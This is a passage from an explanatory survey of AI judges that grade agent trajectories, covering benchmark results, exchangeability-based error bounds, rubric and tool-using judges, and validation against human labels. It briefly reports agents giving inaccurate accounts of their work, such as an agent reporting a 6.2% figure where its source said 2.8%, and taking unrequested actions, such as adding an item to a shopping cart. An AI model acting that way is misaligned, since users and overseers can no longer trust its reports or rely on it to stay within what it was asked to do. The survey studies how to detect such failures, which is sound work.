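*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) bears on whether a team could avoid these problems by choosing the most capable model available. It tested whether general capability carries over to one specialist judgment, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Because the test used written proposals rather than trajectories, its results don't give an error rate for judging agents.

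Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and reported strong confidence about. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preferences 77% of the time.

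The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% on a benchmark where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning did not reliably help. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest, but it was the only model that improved in both of the test's formats.

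The human labels are a weak standard. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubts that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers, unlike the models, could at least talk to a colleague.

Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. A model's rank on general tests is a poor substitute for testing it on the kind of judgment a team needs it to make.

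### What has to stay the same

To make a promise about future cases, a team needs an assumption that links them to the cases it has labelled. The usual one is *exchangeability*. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the labelled cases, each consisting of a trajectory and its correct verdict, and let Zₙ₊₁ be a future case. They are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order:

P(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) = P(Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n+1)) for every reordering π

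When cases are exchangeable, you can't tell from the cases themselves which one came last. Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.) are always exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pile, even though they are not independent.

Suppose a team has 99 labelled failures, and a new failure is exchangeable with them. Ignoring ties, each of the 100 failures is equally likely to get the judge's highest score. If the team sets the judge's threshold at the highest score among the 99, the new failure has a 1% chance of exceeding it. This holds however the judge produces its scores, though a poor judge would pass very few successes at that threshold.

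A team can make the exchangeability assumption reasonable by labelling a random sample of this month's trajectories. The sample is then exchangeable with the rest of the month's trajectories, but it may not be exchangeable with next month's if the shop changes its returns policy or replaces the agent. Labelling only the conversations that led to complaints would break the assumption. Repeated attempts at the same task can also break it, though less obviously. If the labelled set contains 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, an attempt at a new task is not exchangeable with those 1,000, because each of them shares its task with 49 others and the new attempt shares its task with none.

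Without any such assumption, no useful bound is possible. If a judge makes even one kind of mistake, someone could build a workflow entirely from cases of that kind, and the judge's error rate there would be 100%. Labels from the original workflow can't rule this out because they don't show which cases the new one will include. AgentHorizon's hard set comes from a milder version of this selection, and one judge's balanced accuracy was 41 points lower there than on the easy set.

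Even a judge that has never made a mistake can fail when the definition of success changes. Suppose one company counts unconfirmed returns as successes and another counts them as failures. A judge that labels every unconfirmed return correctly for the first company will get them all wrong for the second. The only error bound that holds for every possible change is therefore 100%.

A limited change allows a limited bound. Suppose the judge's error rate on the old workflow is e, and a share δ of the new cases could be anything at all, while the rest come from the old workflow. Then

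new error rate ≤ (1 − δ)e + δ

If e is 5% and δ is 10%, the new error rate is at most 14.5%. But the team has to know δ to use this bound, and it can't always estimate δ from the new trajectories, because the definition of success can change while the trajectories look the same.

### What a guarantee has to specify

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example of a fully stated guarantee in *Noisy but Valid*. Their procedure uses a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge labels to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a tolerance α. If the failure rate is actually α or higher, the probability of certifying the model is at most ζ. In one illustration, α is 25%, ζ is 5%, and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They assume that the samples in each set are i.i.d.

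That guarantee is about the failure rate of the model under evaluation. A guarantee about the judge itself needs five things:

- The judge, including the version of its model, its prompt, its threshold and the software that runs it. The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would be enough to invalidate a bound.
- The population of tasks, along with the agent that attempts them and the definition of success. "Return requests to this shop, handled by this agent" is a population that a team can sample from. "Customer service" is not.
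- The error measured. When 80% of attempts succeed, the judge in the running example rejects 10% of the successes, but 33% of its rejections are wrong.
- The budget, which is the highest error rate the guarantee allows. This has to be above the rate in the sample to leave room for chance. If a judge wrongly rejects 3 of 30 successes, a standard binomial calculation supports a budget of about 24% at 95% confidence, not 10%.
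- The confidence, which refers to the sample of labelled cases. If many teams each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure at 95% confidence, at least 95% of them would get a bound that was true. It is not the probability that any particular verdict is right.

A published benchmark score usually comes with a description of which judge was tested and which error was measured. But the score is calculated from the benchmark's cases, so even with a confidence interval it supports a claim only about more cases of the same kind.

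### How much a broad record is worth

A judge that has been accurate on many different benchmarks is still a better choice than an untested one. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many workflows the tests covered. Suppose a judge's developers have measured it on k workflows, and a new workflow is exchangeable with those k. The chance that the judge's error rate is highest on the new one is 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties and measurement error. With six benchmarks, as in the phone study by Wang and colleagues, that is 1 in 7, or about 14%. Getting it down to 5% would take 19 workflows. Adding thousands of trajectories to the same six benchmarks would make each score more precise but would not lower this chance.

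Exchangeability is also harder to defend for workflows than for trajectories. Researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they can set them up and score them, while companies choose workflows for other reasons. Good results on six sets of phone tasks are fairly strong evidence about a seventh, but weak evidence about an agent that edits a company's database. They can help a team decide which judge to try first and what error rate to expect, but they don't establish the actual rate. For that first choice, the worst result matters as much as the average. A judge that scored 85% on all six benchmarks is safer for an unfamiliar workflow than one that averaged 88% but scored 60% on one of them.

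## Can a general-purpose judge be fitted to each task without retraining?

A team can adapt a general-purpose judge to a task without retraining it by giving it task-specific help at the time of judging, such as criteria for success, access to better evidence, or instructions on how to check. All three have made judges more accurate in tests from 2026, but most of these methods still depended on labelled trajectories during development.

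### Writing criteria for each task

The Universal Verifier, the judge for web tasks that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, writes a new rubric for every task. It consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts around an ordinary large model, usually GPT-5.2. It judges an attempt in eight steps:

1. The model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt. Each criterion has a maximum number of points, and some criteria apply only under a stated condition.
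2. The model scores the attempt using only the agent's recorded actions and messages.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the system keeps the few most relevant ones for each criterion.
4. It extracts evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be false.
5. It scores the criteria again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
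6. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
7. It decides whether the user's goal was achieved, which is the outcome verdict.
8. It locates each mistake in the trajectory and classifies it.

The rubric also gives a process score:

process score = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (maximum points on applicable criteria)

For example, a user asked what a window seat cost on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. It scored 10/13, or 77%, just below the researchers' 80% threshold for passing on process. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied, and the agent would have scored 9/9.

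Most of these steps correct errors in earlier versions. For example, one task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, which the user had not requested. The attempt scored 5/9 and failed under that rubric, but scored 5/6 and passed under one limited to the request.

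Another problem was that an agent could lose points several times for one mistake. One agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The outcome is still a failure, but the Universal Verifier deducts points for the wrong choice and not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, which was reasonable given that choice.

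Early versions also wrote and scored the rubric in a single request, and the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done. Scoring twice, first without screenshots and then with them, helps expose invented claims. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited gave 2.8%.

The side-effect check is separate because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked an agent only to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart.

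Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement during development. But carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, from 55.6% to 42.9% in a study cited by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). In another study the survey cites, human-written rubrics raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. The model-written rubrics focused on features like format and length and often omitted whether the task was feasible or safe.

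*RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that rubrics written by a model without examples were usually sensible but too generic. Giving the model rubrics from similar questions improved the ones it wrote, but they were still worse than human-written rubrics. These studies judged written answers. AgentJudgeBench tested rubrics on agents' tool calls, with mixed results.

A rubric written from the user's request can also miss requirements that come from elsewhere, such as the shop's rule in τ-bench that the agent must ask for confirmation before a return. The team would have to give the model that policy as well.

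### How accurate is the Universal Verifier?

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They ran each older judge with its original model and again with GPT-5.2. The table gives the results for the outcome verdict.

| Judge | Model | Kappa, 140 trajectories | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Kappa, 106 trajectories | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
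|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets, but it rejected about a third of the real successes. In the running example of 30 successes and 70 failures, its error rates on the first set would produce about 20 correct passes and 1 false one. Those passes would be a very clean sample for training data, but they would put the agent's success rate at about 21% instead of 30%.

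Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design, since giving the older judges GPT-5.2 improved their agreement only modestly. But when they ran the Universal Verifier's design on GPT-4o, it passed 36% of the failures, even though its kappa on the first set was 0.53, well above the 0.31 of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. Changing only the model cut the false positives of WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%. The design therefore improved agreement with either model, but the very low false positive rate also required a strict model.

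The design also requires many model calls. The Universal Verifier made 65 for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and 3 criteria, while WebVoyager's judge puts its screenshots into one request. Most of the 65 calls rate individual screenshots, so they can run in parallel and on a smaller model.

The Universal Verifier may well be less accurate elsewhere. Its designers measured successive versions on the 140 trajectories, so the result partly reflects how well they fitted the verifier to that set. They did not use the other 106 trajectories in this way, but the annotators settled those labels after reading the verifier's reasoning. Its kappa was 0.39 against the labels they gave before reading it, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. This weakens the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other.

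All 246 trajectories also came from one agent, Fara-7B, attempting web tasks. The Universal Verifier is called "universal" because it can write a rubric for any web task. The experiments don't show how well it would judge an agent that uses a desktop program or makes a series of database calls.

### Can an AI agent design the judge?

The Universal Verifier's design took the paper's first author three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, could automate this work. In one version, they deleted all the prompts but kept the code and told the agent the general design principles. The agent repeatedly revised the prompts to raise kappa on the 140 trajectories. The system automatically undid any change that increased the false positive rate, and a second agent checked the prompts for memorised test cases.

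The agent finished in about a day and reached a kappa of around 0.55, while the human expert had reached about 0.7. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording in response to individual errors, whereas the expert had looked for broader rules. When the judge failed attempts for trivial reasons, such as not proving that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, the expert told the judge to separate quibbles from critical failures.

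In a second version, the agent started from the expert's best prompts and beat the expert's best result. It made eleven attempts at improvement, one of them a repeat measurement with no changes, and kept four. The most useful change passed the rubric score to the outcome step. If the score was at least 95%, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the attempt.

These improvements are hard to separate from luck. The same prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different runs, partly because the model wrote different rubrics each time. If a designer tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is likely to drop when the judge runs again, as it did in the repeat measurement, where kappa fell back to 0.64.

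### Letting the judge look for evidence

Better criteria don't help if the judge lacks the evidence to tell whether the agent met them. An agentic judge can look for that evidence before it decides. *AJ-Bench* credits the approach to Zhuge and colleagues, who proposed "Agent-as-a-Judge" in 2024 and tested it on agents that write code. Their judge had tools for locating, reading and searching a project's files, according to an early version of the survey by You and colleagues.

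The later version of that survey, from November 2026, defines the process formally. An ordinary judge computes ŷ = J(x, C) from a fixed input. An agentic judge goes through a series of checks:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is the information the judge has before check t, starting with the task and the trajectory. The judge's policy π chooses a check aₜ, such as looking up an order in the shop's database. The check returns a result oₜ, which u adds to that information. After the last check, g turns all the information into a verdict ŷ. You et al. also count systems in which several models examine one another's reasoning, but not systems that only combine the models' votes.

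AJ-Bench measures how much access to the environment helps a judge. Its 155 tasks and 516 trajectories cover web research, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state for the judge to inspect. The table gives F1 scores for two models, each with and without tools.

| Task | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools |
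|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8% | 65.9% | 63.7% | 72.5% |
| Deep web search | 68.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.1% |
| Files | 60.4% | 67.5% | 60.3% | 72.6% |
| Databases | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| PowerPoint | 45.1% | 76.3% | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Word | 48.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Excel | 64.4% | 81.9% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| Overall | 59.0% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 77.3% |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task, by about 13 points overall. The biggest gains were on PowerPoint, perhaps because a record of clicks shows little about how the finished slides look. The office results come from only 104 trajectories, so the estimated differences between programs are imprecise.

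Tools did not fully make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4% at the low reasoning setting, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. Allowing more rounds of interaction improved results, especially when the initial limit was low.

The absolute scores are less impressive than the gains. Even with tools, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of about 67% on both the file and database sets. About half the attempts in each set succeeded, so a judge that passed every attempt would score about the same, because F1 does not count correctly rejected failures.

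You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models trained to judge and found no consistent advantage for the agentic ones. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary one 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, two ordinary models narrowly beat the best agentic judge. Both benchmarks require a judge to pick the better of two written answers, so there is often no hidden state to inspect. Most of the judges also used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison gives reason to doubt that tools help everywhere, but little evidence about their value for judging agents.

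AgentHorizon's tool comparison showed that, even on agent trajectories, the benefit of tools depends on the model. It also depends on what information the tools can access. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agentic judge that could retrieve additional screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while hard-coded checkers agreed on 113. The checkers could read the program's state, which the judge had to infer. In programs such as Blender, the decisive evidence may be in a log or an intermediate file that never appears in full on the screen.

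### Inspecting first, then writing the rubric

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined generated criteria with direct access to the environment. Its judge inspects the environment before writing the rubric, whereas the Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone. For example, if the task is to save a note, VeriCUA's judge first finds out where the app stores its notes.

This order could bring back the problem of criteria that match whatever the agent did. The researchers guard against it by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction. The judge can use what it finds in the environment only to interpret a criterion and decide where to look. For example, the note must exist because the user asked for it, but it doesn't have to be in a particular folder unless the user said so.

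The judge then chooses checks, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot. The software records where each piece of evidence came from. The agent's statement that it saved the note can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that the note exists. When the judge has access to the machine, one reading of stored data is enough to mark a criterion as met, but two separate checks must contradict it before it counts as unmet. If any mandatory criterion is unmet, the attempt fails. If none is unmet but some remain unknown, the judge abstains.

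Sun and colleagues tested this judge on Android phone tasks, OSWorld's desktop tasks and ScienceBoard's scientific software tasks. They compared it with a model that judges the trajectory in one pass and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' own checkers, which can also be wrong. Each cell gives the share of failures the method passed, then the share of successes it rejected.

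| Environment | One-pass judge | Generated checker | VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% / 30.3% | 16.9% / 15.2% | 7.7% / 12.1% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% / 25.0% | 25.9% / 21.9% | 13.9% / 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% / 40.0% | 21.7% / 27.5% | 5.4% / 40.0% | 30% |

VeriCUA wrongly passed at most about half as many failed attempts as either alternative. This is partly because the figures count an abstention as a failing verdict, so abstaining can produce a false negative but never a false positive. That also helps explain why VeriCUA rejected more successes than the generated checker on OSWorld and ScienceBoard. When it did give a verdict, it was right 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of the time. It abstained on the remaining 18–30% of attempts, so a team that wanted a verdict on every attempt would need another way to judge those.

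On the phone tasks, letting the judge read files and databases as well as inspect the screen helped it decide more cases and recognise more successes, without passing more failures.

VeriCUA doesn't need a new checker for each task, but somebody has to give it access to the system the agent works in. On Android, the researchers gave it administrator access to a simulated phone. They recorded the app storage beforehand and saved the phone's state after each attempt so that the judge could identify changes. A company could do much the same in a test environment. Giving a judge such access to live customer records would be harder to justify, even if it could only read them.

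VeriCUA's advantage was smaller when it had only recordings. It was 82.7% accurate on recorded WebArena trajectories, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. The recording did not settle the question for 23% of the trajectories, and the system fell back on a one-pass judgment.

### Giving the judge written instructions

A judge with the right files may still not know what to look for in them. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *SkillTV-Bench* with a written guide to judging, called a JudgeSkill. The guide tells the judge to plan what to check and where, carry out the checks and log the findings, and only then give a verdict. It also describes common ways agents fail.

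The benchmark has 681 attempts at 50 tasks, in fields from finance to robotics. The agents had their own written procedures, called skills. The judge can read these along with the trajectory and the files the agent produced. The researchers set aside 203 attempts at 14 tasks for testing and used the other 478 to improve the guide.

They improved it in rounds. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working in Claude Code, first assessed a sample of the development attempts. A model then reviewed the mistakes, including the evidence that showed the correct answer, and proposed revisions. Some revisions aimed to reduce false passes, some to reduce false rejections, and some to balance the two. A revised guide replaced the current one only if it scored higher on 36 labelled attempts, according to

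G = 0.5 × balanced accuracy + 0.3 × share of failures rejected + 0.2 × precision

On the 203 test attempts, the judge's accuracy rose from 43.8% with no guide to 58.6% with the fourth version. The paper's figures imply that only 47 of these attempts succeeded, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have been 77% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which is more informative here, rose from 56.8% to 63.4%. The false positive rate fell from about 67% to 46%, while the false negative rate rose from 19% to 28%. The guide helped, but the judge is still poor because it passes almost half of all failures.

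The other methods did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 56.0% when it read the attempt directly, and adding tools without a guide raised this by less than a point. A version that generated a rubric for each task scored 53.2%.

Even this judge was useful for choosing between attempts. With one attempt per task, the agent succeeded 22.9% of the time. When it made ten attempts and the system picked one at random from those the judge had passed, the success rate was 33.9% with no guide and 45.5% with the final guide. A judge can help with this choice without being accurate enough to measure performance, because successes only need to be more common among the attempts it passes than among all attempts.

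The benefit varied by field. Accuracy rose by 36.7 points on media and content tasks but did not change on office work or robotics. A general guide may help little when the judge lacks knowledge of the field, although each field had only 13 to 30 test cases.

### Where the labels go

None of these methods needs labels for the particular task to give a verdict. In most cases, though, the designers had already used labels from similar tasks and put what they learned into prompts and rules instead of the model's weights.

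RubricForge, the method of *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, does this most directly. Fine-tuning searches for weights θ that reproduce the labels. RubricForge keeps θ fixed and searches for a rubric text ρ that maximises agreement with them:

A(ρ) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ_ρ(τᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here τᵢ is a labelled trajectory, yᵢ is its correct verdict, ŷ_ρ(τᵢ) is the judge's verdict when it uses the rubric ρ, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. A model reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the rubric, and a separate labelled set is used to choose which version to keep.

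The experiment used a judge with 7 billion parameters and 173 labelled trajectories from τ-bench. On tasks not used to write the rubric, the false positive rate was 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for a general hand-written rubric. This is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half, and the difference is three trajectories. The difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant. People can read the finished rubric and remove a criterion that makes no sense, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. But like a fine-tuned judge, the rubric can reproduce flaws in the benchmark's definition of success.

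The Universal Verifier used its 140 labelled trajectories less directly, through a designer who studied the errors and wrote general rules. SkillTV-Bench gives a rough estimate of how much the labels contribute. The first version of the guide raised accuracy from 43.8% to 50.8%, and revising it from labelled mistakes added another 7.8 points. About half the gain therefore came from ordinary advice about checking, which a team could write without labels.

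The other half came from tasks that Han and colleagues say were separate from the test tasks. If so, lessons from one set of tasks can carry over to others, at least within the same benchmark. The separation is less certain because the 36 attempts used to decide which revisions to keep cover "all 14 task families", and the test set also has 14 tasks.

The plain agentic judges in AJ-Bench come closest to needing no labels, since the researchers gave them tools and let them decide how to use them. VeriCUA's verdicts also need no labels from the target task, but its designers had to choose rules such as how many contradictions are enough to fail an attempt. Requiring more contradictions makes the judge more cautious but leaves more cases undecided. Without labels, a team can set that number but can't tell how it affects the judge's errors.

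Labels that a team uses to fit a judge can't also show how accurate the judge is. If the team has 100 labelled conversations and revises the prompt until the judge agrees with 95 of the labels, the 95% is not a fair estimate of accuracy on new conversations, because the team chose the prompt to fit those 100. To measure accuracy, the team needs labelled conversations that it didn't use for the revisions.

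## How is a judge checked against people for one workflow?

A team can measure a judge's error rates on its own workflow by having people label a sample of trajectories and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The result depends heavily on how the team chooses the sample, what the labellers see before they decide, and how many cases they label.

### The steps in order

1. **Write down what success means.** People and the judge should work from the same text, and it should settle the cases most likely to cause arguments. For the shop's returns, it should say whether an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm has succeeded.
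2. **Draw the sample.** It should cover the usual kinds of task and every agent the judge will assess, with enough successes and failures to estimate both error rates. One attempt at each of fifty tasks is worth much more than fifty attempts at one. If successes are rare, the team can add extra ones, but it must then weight the results to get a fair estimate of precision or accuracy. If it used the judge's own verdicts to find them, the error rates need weighting too.
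3. **Have at least two people label each trajectory.** They should work separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third person can settle disagreements.
4. **Tune on some tasks and test on others.** Splitting by trajectory isn't enough, because the judge's prompt could then be fitted to a task that also appears in the test.
5. **Report both error rates, with intervals.** Overall agreement can hide a judge that passes most failures.
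6. **Compare the judge with people.** How often the labellers agree with one another limits how closely any judge can match them.
7. **Set the pass mark before testing.** A team that collects training data from the judge's passes might require a low false positive rate, while one that discards rejected attempts might care more about false negatives. The requirement should apply to the worse end of the interval.
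8. **Repeat the check after any change** to the judge, the agent, the tasks or the definition of success.

### How precise is the result?

Suppose the judge agrees with the reference labels on 90 of 100 test trajectories. A different 100 from the same workflow would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

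where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is (0.919 ± 0.062)/1.038, or roughly 83% to 94%.

The intervals for the error rates are wider because each rate uses only part of the sample. The judge in the running example passed 14 of 70 failures, so its false positive rate is 20%, with an interval of 12% to 31%. It rejected 3 of 30 successes, so its false negative rate is 10%, with an interval of 3% to 26%. Even a measured rate of zero is uncertain: in one test by Rosset and colleagues, the Universal Verifier passed none of about 59 failed attempts, but the interval for its false positive rate extends to 6%.

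Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels. To estimate a false positive rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs about 250 failed trajectories, or about 350 trajectories in total if 70% fail. In Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, reviewers spent 24 to 36 minutes on each conversation. At half an hour per label, labelling 350 trajectories twice would take 350 hours.

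### The alternative annotator test

An 80% agreement rate between a judge and people could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how hard the cases are. If two people are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). A perfect judge would agree with each of them only 95% of the time.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal comparison between a judge and individual people. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and measures whether that person or the judge agrees more with the remaining annotators. On each item, each one's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.

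Suppose annotators A and B label a conversation a success, C labels it a failure, and the judge also labels it a success. When the test leaves out C, the judge matches both remaining annotators and C matches neither, so the judge does better. When the test leaves out A, the judge and A both match B but not C, so they tie.

For annotator j, let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as j, and ρ_j the share on which j does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats j if a t-test shows, after correcting for the number of annotators, that

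ρ_judge > ρ_j − ε

The allowance ε reflects that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators the judge beats, and the judge passes the test if this rate is at least 0.5.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 conversations C does better than the judge on 15, the judge does better on 8, and they tie on the rest, which puts C ahead by 7 percentage points. The judge would beat C with ε = 0.2 but not with ε = 0.1. Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical annotator, and the team decides beforehand how much worse is acceptable.

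The test's result can differ greatly from what raw agreement suggests. On WAX, a dataset where people choose among 16 possible relationships between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time. It still passed because it beat half of the annotators, and pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts, even though the allowance was more generous (0.2, compared with 0.1 on WAX). The MT-Bench result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had labelled only about 82 items, usually with only one other person to compare against.

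The test has two important weaknesses when the judge is grading agents. It rewards a judge for matching the other annotators, so if they all give too much credit to plausible-looking work, a judge that makes the same mistake will do well. It can also pass a useless judge when most attempts have the same outcome. If 95% of attempts fail and people label every attempt correctly, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure ties on 95% of cases and loses on only 5%, which is within the allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, but a team should still report both error rates.

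*AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require the same people to label every item, so a team can divide the work among several reviewers. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and tests whether agreement within the panel gets meaningfully worse. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the real-world setups.

### When two verdicts are reasonable

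Some disagreements aren't mistakes. If a user asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent uses OpenTable, a reviewer might find both "success" and "failure" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Labelling forms usually make reviewers pick one answer, which hides the difference between a divided group and an undecided one. If half the reviewers choose "pass", they might firmly disagree with the other half, or everyone might find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, reviewers' views can be recovered only if the form lets reviewers give a distinct answer for every combination of verdicts they might accept. For a pass-or-fail task, a "maybe" option for cases where both verdicts are reasonable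 would do this.

Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. Suppose reviewers who accept both answers usually choose "success", while a judge that also accepts both usually chooses "failure". They will often seem to disagree about these cases even though they assess them the same way. A less careful judge that leans towards "success" could get a higher agreement score.

Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices with *response sets*, in which a rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The tasks involved rating text for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factuality, so the size of the effect on agent trajectories is unknown.

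The size also depends on how many ambiguous cases there are. An earlier version of the paper included a case study on toxic comments. Its data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". With a share of 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge for deciding which comments to filter. At 30%, Mistral Small matched 84% of the human filtering decisions and Sonnet matched 55%, yet Sonnet still scored higher on ordinary agreement.

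Clearer instructions can also save labelling work. In the same version's simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one. A team checking an agent judge could add the "maybe" option, then decide how to treat those cases based on its purpose. For example, if the team wants clean training data, it could count them all as failures.

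### Showing annotators the judge's reasoning

The table shows how much a judge can change human labels. Outside annotators labelled 106 web trajectories for Rosset and colleagues, first on their own and then while seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The judge's verdicts were the same at both stages, so every difference in the table comes from changes in the human labels.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
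|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the labels | 79% | 91% |
| Judge's kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The changes affected 16.6% of outcome verdicts, and some clearly corrected oversights. One task asked for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator initially trusted the agent's answer because it had set the right filters, but the judge identified a cheaper car still visible in the results. In another case, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can check both errors against the recording without relying on the judge.

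Other changes may reflect *anchoring*, the tendency to move towards an answer one has just seen. In 33 of the 34 changes, the annotator ended up agreeing with the judge. That would happen if the judge was usually right, but also if annotators deferred to a confident explanation. The study had no comparison group that reviewed its labels again without seeing the judge's verdict, so it can't separate the two effects.

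Even if every change was a real correction, the second set of labels would overstate the judge's accuracy. Annotators have a reason to look again when the judge's verdict conflicts with theirs, but not when they made the same mistake as the judge. The review therefore removes many of the human errors that lowered the judge's measured accuracy but leaves most of those that raised it.

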